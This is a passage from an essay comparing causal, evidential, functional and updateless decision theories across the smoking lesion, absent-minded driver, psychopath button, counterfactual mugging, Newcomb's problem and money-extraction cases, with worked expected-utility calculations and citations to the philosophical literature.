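| X plays up | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| X plays down | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |

Right is better for Y whatever X does, so the only equilibrium is down and right, where each program gets 2. But if the programmer submits a Y that always plays left, X deduces this and plays up, so X gets 1 and Y gets 3. A programmer who wanted prizes would therefore have good reason to submit such a Y. The second criterion does not cover games like this one, since its specific requirements apply only to one-player and zero-sum games, where the program's guarantees hold.

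### The smoking lesion

The Smoking Lesion is the standard evidence that EDT fails the second criterion. Suppose that 20% of people have a lesion that always causes cancer, and that nobody else gets cancer. The smoking rate is 90% among people with the lesion and 30% among people without it. Cancer lowers an agent's utility by 100 units, and smoking raises it by 1. The agent does not know whether she has the lesion.

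An EDT agent asks how likely the lesion is given each act. Smokers with the lesion make up 18% of the population (90% of 20%) and smokers without it 24% (30% of 80%), so the probability of the lesion given smoking is 18/42, or about 43%. Abstainers with the lesion make up 2% of the population and abstainers without it 56%, so the probability given abstaining is 2/58, or about 3.4%. A CDT agent uses a 20% probability of the lesion for both acts, because smoking does not affect the lesion.

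| | EDT's expected utility | CDT's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 − 42.9 = −41.9 | 1 − 20 = −19 |
| Abstain | −3.4 | −20 |

The EDT agent therefore abstains and the CDT agent smokes. Suppose 1,000 people in this position all follow EDT. About 200 of them have the lesion and get cancer anyway, and all 1,000 give up the pleasure of smoking, so their average payoff is −20. If they had all followed CDT, it would have been −19. CDT's followers therefore do better than EDT's here, although they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem.

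Many decision theorists agree that the agent should smoke. *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory* (Mohajeri, 2023) lists Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms, Joyce and several other causal decision theorists who hold this view. It also lists Richard Jeffrey, who developed the main evidential theory, and Ralph Wedgwood, who has his own theory.

An agent whose theory meets orthonormal's list has to smoke here and one-box in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper argued that no rational agent could consistently do both, because in each problem something outside the agent's causal control settles the large payoff, and the agent then chooses whether to take a small sure gain. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a test from Yudkowsky's earlier work. If a CDT agent is offered a binding commitment to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, it will accept, because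 the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. But it will refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, because that does nothing to prevent cancer. So even a CDT agent treats the two problems differently. FDT uses this difference directly, since the predictor's forecast depends on what the agent's decision function outputs and the lesion does not. An FDT agent therefore assigns the same probability of cancer to both acts, and smokes.

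### The tickle defense

Some defenders of EDT deny that it recommends abstaining. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has the evidence that her act would give her. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, her desire to smoke is evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defense, after the inner sensation from which the agent is supposed to learn about the lesion.

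To illustrate this with the figures above, suppose that the lesion always produces a craving, that a third of people without the lesion also have the craving, and that 90% of people with the craving smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Nobody else smokes. These assumptions reproduce the original smoking rates of 90% and 30%. An agent who notices the craving should put the probability of the lesion at 3/7, or about 43%. That probability is the same whether she smokes or abstains, so the craving "screens off" the act from the lesion. EDT then values smoking at −41.9 and abstaining at −42.9, so the agent smokes. An agent without the craving can rule out the lesion, and she may smoke too if she would enjoy it.

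The result holds only if the screening is nearly perfect. Because cancer is 100 times as important as smoking, EDT goes back to abstaining if smoking raises the probability of the lesion by more than one percentage point. Suppose the lesion also weakens self-control in a way the agent cannot detect, so that among people with the craving, 95% of those with the lesion smoke and 80% of the others do. The probability of the lesion is about 47% for those who smoke and 16% for those who abstain, so an EDT agent abstains whatever she knows about her cravings.

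Critics have made the same point in general terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis and John Pollock objected that a decision theory should also advise agents who do not know their own beliefs and desires, or who do not choose on the basis of them. Paul Horwich added that an agent may know what she believes and wants without knowing how these produce her choice. Eells responded with a version in which the agent keeps updating as she deliberates. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that even this version does not always match CDT, and that where it does, it gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

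The defense is stronger for an agent who knows that she follows EDT. The statistics describe people in general, many of whom smoke on impulse. If the lesion affects only impulsive people, the statistics are irrelevant to her. If it works by leading people to adopt a decision theory that favors smoking, she already knows which theory she has adopted, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. And if everyone in her position follows EDT and reaches the same decision from the same information, that decision cannot distinguish those with the lesion from those without it. An EDT agent who understood this would not regard smoking as bad news. But the argument shows only that an agent who abstained for evidential reasons would have mistaken beliefs, not that EDT's formula rules out such beliefs.

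The tickle defense can also make EDT fail orthonormal's fourth criterion while helping it pass the second. An agent who knows the beliefs and desires that a predictor relied on can treat her own choice as no further evidence of the prediction, and she will then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a result Eells welcomed. But if the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does, her choice can still be evidence of the prediction. EDT might then pass both criteria by smoking and still one-boxing against a predictor as good as Omega.

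EDT may also fail in problems other than the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it fails for similar reasons in problems where the tickle defense does not help. Vassend's *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* presents cases outside the Newcomb family that CDT can model adequately but, he argues, EDT cannot.

### A driver with no memory

*Decision Theories* treats choosing as simple when there are no other agents. Sniffnoy replied that CDT and EDT differ even then, and gave the smoking lesion problem as an example. orthonormal answered that EDT is clearly wrong about that problem, and knew of no one-player game that CDT gets wrong or on which CDT and TDT disagree.

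A possible example is the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. A driver's route has two exits that look the same. Taking the first is worth 0, taking the second gets him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

Because he cannot tell the exits apart, he needs one plan for both. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

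4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The best value of p is 2/3, which gives him an expected payoff of 4/3. Always exiting would give him 0 and always continuing would give him 1, so he does best by randomizing.

Now suppose that he has adopted this plan and arrives at an exit. He always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second two thirds of the time, so he might put the probability that he is at the first at 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5. If he recalculates the best p for the rest of the journey with that probability fixed, he maximizes

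3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

The maximum is at p = 1/3. He seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan, although he always knew he would reach an exit and has learned nothing surprising. If he had planned from the start to continue with probability 1/3, his expected payoff would have been only 1.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that this calculation gives the driver too much control, because at an exit he decides only what to do there and should hold fixed what he does at the other one. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Continuing now is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, since the rest of the journey is worth 2 if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second. Exiting now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. With any other value of p, he would have a reason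 to depart from it.

A causal decision theorist would recommend holding the other decision fixed, so on this reading CDT passes. But the reply also shows that a single driver can face the same problem as an agent playing a game with a copy of itself. The driver makes his other decision in the same way as the present one, but CDT treats the two as independent.

Suppose instead that the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and driving past both 4. If the driver is sure that he always exits, he concludes that he is at the first exit and that if he continued, he would take the second exit and get 0. So he exits and gets 1. If he is sure that he always continues, continuing is the better act, and he gets 4. Both plans are stable, because the driver has no reason to deviate from either once he expects to follow it, so CDT's formula alone does not rule out the worse one. A theory that chooses one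 plan for both exits, as UDT does, would always continue and get 4.

CDT can avoid the bad result with an extra rule. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, discusses how an agent should choose when its deliberation could settle in more than one stable state, and he prefers the view that only the best of them is rational. Under that rule, the driver would pass both exits. But the rule is an addition to CDT's formula, so whether CDT always gets one-player games right depends on the version of CDT.

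### The psychopath button

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan published a more direct challenge, in which an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without psychopaths, but not if she is one. She is confident that she is not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button, though pressing it would not make her one.

Schwarz gives pressing the button a value of 10 if the agent is not a psychopath and −90 if she is, and doing nothing a value of 0. If she starts out 5% confident that she is a psychopath, CDT values pressing at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so it seems to recommend pressing. But anyone who presses is almost certainly a psychopath and is about to die. An EDT agent takes this into account and does nothing. Many people think this is the right answer, which would make the button a one-player problem where EDT beats CDT.

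Schwarz replies that the calculation stops too early. Once the agent is inclined to press, she has evidence that she is a psychopath, and pressing looks worse. If she becomes inclined not to press, she regains her confidence that she is not a psychopath, and pressing looks better, so neither decision is stable. The calculation also assumes that she can be rational, know that she is rational, and still be confident that she is not a psychopath. But if pressing were rational, she would expect to press and would have to conclude that she is probably a psychopath.

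According to Schwarz, CDT implies that she should be undecided between the two acts, with a 10% inclination to press. She is then 10% confident that she is a psychopath, and pressing has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as doing nothing. On one account, a chance process in her mind then determines what she does. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce also argue that deliberation in such cases should end in a probability distribution over acts. They disagree about whether the agent's future regret counts against an act.

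This keeps CDT consistent, but the results may still be poor. Suppose one in ten of these undecided agents is a psychopath, and exactly those agents press. The whole group's average payoff is then −9, whereas it would be 0 if nobody pressed. This comparison assumes that pressing is correlated with psychopathy even among agents who follow CDT and leave the act to chance. If the process that selects the act is unrelated to psychopathy, the correlation disappears and the average is 0 again. So the verdict on CDT depends on whether a correlation in the general population also holds among people who follow the theory, just as the verdict on EDT did in the lesion case.

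Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, denies that CDT recommends indecision. In his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he adds a second button, B, which also kills all psychopaths and costs a small fee, but pressing it is not evidence that the agent is a psychopath. If her only options are B and doing nothing, she should press B. If she has to press either B or the original button, A, CDT recommends A, because it saves her the fee whether or not she is a psychopath. Since A beats B and B beats doing nothing, Ahmed concludes that A must beat doing nothing, and that CDT is committed to pressing A.

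Schwarz answers that the value of A changes with the other options, because the options affect what the agent expects herself to do. If she must choose between A and B, she should expect to press A, infer that she is a psychopath, and value A at −90. If doing nothing is an option, she reaches the undecided state, where A is worth 0. The two comparisons rest on different beliefs, so they can't be combined into a ranking. This answer is consistent, but it makes CDT's verdicts, unlike EDT's, depend on the agent's beliefs about her own choice.

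Ahmed's own view is not that Egan refuted CDT. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem and similar cases do not already refute CDT, the button does not either. Others have tried to bring CDT's answer closer to the common intuition:

- Jeffrey's idea of ratification, which causal theorists have adapted, tells an agent to choose an act that still looks best on the supposition that she will do it. Here neither act passes the test, so the rule gives no advice unless she has further options.
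- Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, considers related problems that include a safe option and shows that CDT takes the risk in them only if the agent is neutral about risk. A causal theorist could therefore build in an aversion to risk or reject the intuition in favor of safety.
- MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, suggests that people are unsure which decision theory is correct and should take that uncertainty into account. He argues that this can make sense of the intuition that one should smoke in the lesion case and also leave the button alone.

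A repair that handles one of these cases can easily fail the other. Dorothy Edgington proposed a causal theory in which the agent weights each outcome by the probability, given that she performs the act, that the act brings the outcome about. The theory therefore takes account of what pressing the button would reveal about her. Mohajeri tests it on a version of the smoking case in which smokers have a 60% chance of cancer and other people have a 20% chance. A long life is worth 10, a short life 0, and smoking adds 1. Smoking helps to bring about an outcome such as "a short life with the pleasure of smoking" because it causes the pleasure, even though it has no effect on the length of the agent's life. The weights therefore equal the ordinary conditional probabilities. Smoking gets a value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and quitting gets 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the theory recommends quitting,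 as EDT does.

Edgington calculated 11 for smoking and 0 for quitting, but only by asking whether each act affects the length of the agent's life and ignoring the rest of the outcome. Mohajeri finds no simple general rule behind that choice and argues that Edgington's theory gives the same answers as EDT in every problem.

FDT has its own difficulty with Egan's cases. In the murder lesion case, an assassin knows that pulling the trigger is evidence of a brain lesion that ruins his aim. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends FDT, argues that FDT gets this alleged counterexample right once the case is described correctly. As with the smoking lesion, the description has to specify whether the lesion acts through the agent's decision procedure or bypasses it.

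### Counterfactual mugging

UDT departs more obviously from CDT. In the counterfactual mugging problem, Omega tosses a fair coin and explains the rules to the agent. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent knows the coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

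A CDT agent refuses, because paying now has no good effect. An EDT agent that conditions on the result of the toss also refuses, because paying would be evidence only about winnings it already knows it will not receive. A UDT agent pays, because it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility before the toss. With dollars as utility, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, the UDT agent accepts a certain loss of $100 because of winnings it would have received after heads.

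If "at least as good as CDT's answers" applies to each situation as the agent finds it, UDT fails, because a UDT agent ends up $100 poorer than a CDT agent that has seen the coin land the same way. orthonormal acknowledged that UDT deliberately accepts worse results in some rounds in exchange for a better average. If the standard is instead the agent's average over both results of the toss, UDT is $4,950 ahead and CDT has the inferior answer. The second standard fits the tournament better, because a programmer who wants the highest average payoff per game would submit the program that pays.

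Before the coin toss, CDT also uses the average as its standard. If Omega had not yet made its prediction, a CDT agent would sign a binding promise to pay, because the promise would cause Omega to expect payment. Causal decision theorists can still hold that it is rational to make the promise but irrational to pay without one, and many of them take the same view of one-boxing. UDT's supporters think it is rational to pay even without the promise.

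The stricter demand for "the right answer in 1-player games" may not apply to counterfactual mugging. Only one person has a choice to make, but what Omega does after heads depends on how that person decides. In the tournament, this is not a one-player game, because Omega's output depends on the agent's code. The criterion does not specify whether a predictor counts as a player, or whether to judge an answer before or after the agent learns which situation it is in. UDT violates the criterion only if every answer has to match CDT's result after the agent has observed the coin, and a CDT agent that could commit itself beforehand would not hold itself to that standard.

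## One-boxing on Newcomb's problem

orthonormal's fourth criterion requires a theory to one-box on Newcomb's problem. To a convinced two-boxer, one-boxing is a fault that the list counts as a merit.

orthonormal treats the answer as settled because the list is meant to find theories whose followers do better than CDT's, and one-boxers do far better in this problem. *Decision Theories* also anticipates the complaint that a contrived puzzle can always make a rational agent lose to a foolish one. Newcomb's problem is different, according to orthonormal, because the payoff depends only on which act the predictor expects, not on the reasoning behind it. That is enough for a programmer choosing an entry for the tournament. It will not satisfy a philosopher who wants to know which choice is rational for someone already standing in front of the boxes, and who doubts that the richer agent is always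 the more rational one.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. With dollars as utility and probabilities conditional on the choice, the expected values are

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

One-boxing is ahead if 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, which means that p must be above 0.5005.

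| Accuracy p | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 0.75 | $750,000 | $251,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The threshold is low because the clear box holds so little. If the clear box holds S and the opaque box may hold L, the threshold is 1/2 + S/(2L). With $500,000 in the clear box, p would have to be above 0.75.

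The calculation assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Without that assumption, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the probability given two-boxing by more than S/L, which is 0.1 percentage points in the standard problem. A predictor can have a good overall record without meeting this condition. For example, if nine people in ten one-box, a predictor that always predicts one-boxing is right 90% of the time. But the box is then always full, so even an EDT agent that knew this would take both boxes.

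### The premise in dispute

The argument for two-boxing does not use p at all. It runs as follows:

1. The opaque box is already full or already empty, and the choice cannot causally affect which.
2. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing if the box is full, and $1,000 more if it is empty.
3. If one option is better in every state, and the choice cannot causally affect which state obtains, the agent should take that option.
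4. So the agent should take both boxes.

A one-boxer who relies on the expected values above can accept the first two steps and reject the third. Causal theorists hold that dominance reasoning requires only that the states be causally independent of the acts. Greene explains that evidential theorists require evidential independence, meaning that news of the act would not change the probabilities of the states. The contents of the opaque box are causally but not evidentially independent of the choice.

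The disagreement is easier to see if we instead divide the possibilities into two states by whether the prediction is correct or wrong.

| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither option dominates. An evidential theorist has no objection to the table because its states are evidentially independent of the choice, since the prediction is correct with probability p either way. A causal theorist objects that the choice affects which column the agent is in. If the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction correct and taking both makes it wrong.

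James Joyce tells a version of the story in which a psychologist who knows you well stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. Last Friday he paid a million dollars into your account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept it. Greene thinks this version makes it especially clear that refusing the bill has no effect on your bank balance. But the expected values are the same as before, so someone who rejects the third step has no new reason to accept it.

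The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an oversimplification to say, as some people do, that an infallible predictor ends the dispute because the agent then simply chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,000. An agent who one-boxes is certain to get the million, but would still have done better by taking both boxes. Jordan Howard Sobel similarly argues that certainty does not change the character of the problem. Certainty does not change the recommendation of evidential decision theory either, since it already favors one-boxing by a clear margin when the predictor is 51% accurate.

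### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often argue from results, asking why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes two forms of this argument. In the weaker form, one-boxers claim that one-boxing has the higher expected return and that rational agents maximize expected return. This assumes that EDT is right, because "expected return" here means EDT's expected utility. In the better form, they start from a fact that both sides accept, that people who follow EDT's advice in Newcomb's problem end up richer on average. They then argue that the best explanation of this fact is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not.

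Gibbard and Harper offered a different explanation, which Lewis and Joyce accepted. If a good predictor richly rewards the irrational behavior it expects, irrational people will be rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) gave the two-boxers' excuse: "When we made our choices, there were no millions to be had." He preferred to call the money a "pre-reward" because the irrational act does not cause it. Joyce adds that a two-boxer makes the best of the situation, whereas a one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind.

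Wells supports this reply with a case in which the predictor looks only at eye color, putting the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaving the box empty for everyone else. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and makes $1,000,000 each time. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is richer but gives up $1,000 a month by leaving a box behind, and Green could not have done better. Wells argues that Newcomb's problem is similar. Suppose the predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have. People with the property get a chance at the million that the others never get, and this explains the difference in wealth.

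One-boxers deny that the cases are alike. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor punishes two-boxers, not rational agents, and that anyone can get the high payout by predictably taking one box. They also think that causal theorists cannot treat the claim that the problem rewards irrationality as an independent argument against a new theory, since whether one-boxing is irrational is the question at issue. Greene also denies that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. The reward is for predicted one-boxing, and he reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as claiming only that one-boxing happens to be irrational.

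The comparison with eye color depends on how the predictor works. Green would still have green eyes if he adopted a policy of one-boxing, and he would then leave with nothing. If the neural property is also unrelated to how the agent reasons, Newcomb's problem is close to the Smoking Lesion, and the one-boxers' wealth doesn't support their theory. But if the scan reveals how the agent will reason about the boxes, the opportunities are unequal because of the agents' reasoning, which is what the argument is trying to compare. A causal theorist can still insist that the scan is over before the agent chooses.

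Lewis called the result a standoff. A fair comparison of two groups holds fixed everything that their choices make no difference to. The two sides disagree about whether the choice makes a difference, in the relevant sense, to the box's contents. The argument from riches therefore persuades mainly people who already reject the third step of the dominance argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Terry Horgan, Paul Horwich, Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden among the defenders of one-boxing and notes that Adam Bales rejects the argument that two-boxing is irrational.

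Some causal theorists still want to connect rationality with wealth. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow develops a new causal theory on which the sign of rationality is creating wealth over the long run, not having it. Presumably the two-boxer then gets credit for the extra $1,000, while the one-boxer gets no credit for finding a full box.

### Rational acts and rational agents

Greene treats the dispute as a disagreement about what to vary in an experiment. An experimenter testing the act would hold the prediction fixed, change only what the agent does, and find that two-boxing always pays $1,000 more. An experimenter testing the decision theory would give agents different theories before the predictor examines them, and let the predictions differ accordingly. With a near-perfect predictor, the agents whose theory recommends one-boxing would end up about $999,000 ahead. The two results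 are consistent, since both follow from the description of the problem.

A causal theorist can accept a compromise described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. On this view, an agent who has not cultivated the disposition may have made a mistake earlier, but taking both boxes is still rational in the agent's current circumstances.

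This removes much of the dispute over what to build. If the predictor will examine the finished program, then under CDT the programmer should submit a one-boxer. A convinced two-boxer can therefore accept orthonormal's fourth criterion as a specification for a program while denying that it describes a rational choice. *On Functional Decision Theory* grants that it makes sense to ask which rule an engineer should install, but points out that the answer depends on the environment. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. This agent would two-box in Newcomb's problem, which he accepts because such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

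The compromise leaves open what an agent should do after acquiring the disposition. The philosopher David Gauthier held that if a plan maximized expected utility when the agent could have adopted it, carrying it out later is rational too. Greene finds that success-first theories of this kind have trouble specifying the moment from which to judge a plan:

- Gauthier's proposal recommends one-boxing if the moment comes before the prediction and two-boxing if it comes after, and Gauthier does not say which to use.
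- Edward McClennen's "resolute" agent keeps to resolutions it has actually made. If it first hears of the predictor when it sees the boxes, it has made no resolution, and it takes both.
- Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" agent follows the strategy it would have chosen before it had any evidence at all. On a causal reading, it then has to ask how likely it is that the prediction still lies in the future. With a near-perfect predictor, it one-boxes only if that probability is above 0.001, and there is no obvious way to determine the probability.

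Greene also accepts that his approach is limited if the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, because the agent's decision theory then had no causal influence on the prediction. An experiment could test only the process that produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. Someone who defends one-boxing by its causal benefits to the agent therefore cannot defend it in this case. FDT still one-boxes, because the prediction can depend on the agent's decision function without the agent having caused it. Greene mentions FDT as a possible solution to this timing problem.

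### Routes to one box, and transparent boxes

EDT, TDT and FDT all one-box when the box is opaque, but for different reasons. An EDT agent one-boxes because doing so is evidence that the box is full. A TDT agent models its decision as the cause of both its act and any valid prediction of the act, so in its model, deciding to one-box causes the prediction that fills the box. An FDT agent one-boxes because the prediction depends on the output of its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that because an accurate predictor accurately represents that function, the agent in effect has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind.

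These reasons come apart if the agent can see into both boxes before choosing, a variant that Gibbard and Harper discussed.

| | Second box opaque | Both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box |
| EDT | Two-box only if the choice is no evidence of the prediction | Two-box |
| FDT | One-box | One-box |

An EDT agent that can see the million gets no further evidence from its choice about whether the money is there. Taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so it takes both. If it sees that the second box is empty, it takes both for the same reason. The predictor expects this, so EDT agents usually find an empty box and leave with $1,000, just like CDT agents. FDT evaluates the output of its decision function without holding fixed that it sees the money, so it does not take the $1,000.

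The expected payoff depends on which act the predictor is predicting, because an agent might one-box if it saw a full box and two-box if it saw an empty one. Suppose the predictor fills the box if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing the million, and is right 99% of the time. An agent that would one-box on seeing the million, but takes the $1,000 if the box is empty, gets an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always takes both gets an average of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

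Schwarz calls FDT's advice here "insane". Whatever the agent sees, it would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so CDT's followers do better among agents who see the same contents. FDT's followers do better only if the comparison includes how often each kind of agent faces a full box. This is the same disagreement as with the opaque box, though one-boxing is harder to accept when the agent knows what the boxes contain.

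When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers agreed with EDT. After some discussion, many of them accepted that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. One class is weak evidence about opinion in general, but it suggests that one-boxing may appeal to people more as a commitment than as good news about what the box contains.

Another argument for giving the same answer in both versions rests on a principle Greene cites from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve: if an agent can infer that it would regard a particular option as best whatever the missing information turned out to be, it should choose that option now. An EDT agent violates this principle because it takes only one box when it doesn't look, even though it knows it would take both if it looked, whatever it saw. CDT avoids this mismatch by taking both boxes in both versions,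 and FDT avoids it by taking one box in both. orthonormal's criterion covers only the standard problem, so EDT can satisfy it despite changing its answer when the contents are visible.

That change can be expensive. Wells describes a version in which the agent may look into the opaque box for free but must pay a fee to choose without looking. With a 90% reliable predictor, an EDT agent expects $900,000 if it does not look and $101,000 if it does, so it will pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. Wells does not consider this a fair argument from riches against EDT, because the predictor again gives some agents better opportunities than others.

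He therefore constructs a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and obviously should not pay. But a predictor has forecast what the agent will do and set a light as follows:

- If the box holds the check and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free, the light is on.
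- If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects the agent to pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, a second coin toss settles whether the light is on.

The agent can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent sees the light on. If the agent pays for the box, the predictor expected this, and the light could be on only if the box holds the check. Paying is therefore worth $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. Taking the box for free carries a one-in-three chance of the invoice and is worth about $2,667, so the agent pays for the box. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000, so the agent also pays for the box.

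The EDT agent can foresee that looking will lead it to pay for the box either way, for an average loss of $2,000. So it pays the $2,000 fee instead of looking and then takes the box for free, which reduces its average loss to $1,000. A CDT agent looks, ignores the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Unequal opportunities can't explain the difference, since the coin gives everyone the check half the time. This argument counts against EDT but not against one-boxing. A theory that chose the best policy in advance would also look and take the box for free, because the prediction has no effect on what the box contains.

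### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem never gives up anything he already had. He knows that the opaque box is probably empty, and he would not pay more than $1,000 to play. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a CDT agent does hand over money, even though it could walk away with no loss.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and both parties believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box the buyer chooses therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average and the buyer expects to lose $0.25. Agents who follow EDT or another theory that one-boxes buy neither box.

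A CDT agent uses the probabilities it had before taking its own choice into account. Let p0, p1 and p2 be its probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the purchase of B1, and the purchase of B2. B1 contains $3 with probability p0 + p2, and B2 with probability p0 + p1. Since p0, p1 and p2 add up to 1, these two sums add up to 1 + p0, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing $3. By CDT's calculation, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the agent buys. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

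So far the buyer loses only in expectation, and causal theorists dispute which expectations matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot bind itself on Monday to refuse the boxes. It expects to buy one on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. Refusing both offers would have lost it nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss in this way a Dutch book.

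The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, so the scheme can work even if CDT agents are hard to predict, as causal theorists might argue. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can still profit by replacing the $3 with an amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). People are at least this predictable in rock-paper-scissors, and a seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

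A buyer could escape the original scheme by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict. Standard CDT permits this if the two boxes look equally good but never requires it, so some CDT agents will still lose. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a seller who can tell whether the buyer is choosing at random and empties both boxes if so. Randomizing then causes a loss, and CDT advises against it. Ratification does not help a predictable buyer either, because if the buyer expects to take one box, the other looks better, and if it expects to take neither, both look worth buying.

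Another defense is that agents often have good reason to change their plans. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing. Afterward it two-boxes, because it can no longer causally influence what is in the box. An EDT agent similarly changes its plan when it sees into transparent boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept both explanations but argue that neither applies to the sale, since nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The agent treats its future choice as a fact to predict and its present choice as under its control.

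A causal theorist could respond by following the policy that CDT would have chosen on Monday. This avoids the sure loss, but the agent still buys a box if there is no earlier decision. It also makes the answer to Newcomb's problem depend on trivial details. If the agent decides whether to eat a peppermint before the predictor examines the agent, one-boxing is the best policy at the time of that decision, so the agent takes one box, whereas without the peppermint decision it takes both.

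Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the sale a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but avoiding the sale does not require one-boxing. They describe a modified causal theory in which the agent keeps a range of possible probabilities instead of settling on exact ones, and judges each option by the least favorable probabilities in that range. B1 is probably empty on some of these and B2 is probably empty on others, so the agent buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is still better by $1,000 whatever probability the agent gives to a full box. The modified theory therefore declines the seller's offer but still fails orthonormal's fourth criterion.

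## Mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would like to predict an opponent that is trying to predict it, whereas in Newcomb's problem only one side predicts the other. *Decision Theories* requires that a new theory achieve mutual cooperation with some agents that would end up in mutual defection with a CDT agent. The theory must also never cooperate with a partner that defects.

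A theory can easily achieve mutual cooperation with conditional cooperators or avoid exploitation by defectors if it only has to do one. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 50 and mutual defection gives each 30, while a lone defector gets 70 and the cooperator gets 10. An agent that always cooperates gets 50 with conditional cooperators but only 10 with defectors. An agent that always defects gets at least 30, but it misses the 50 from mutual cooperation because conditional cooperators defect against it. To do both, a better theory has to distinguish conditional cooperators from defectors.

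### The symmetry argument

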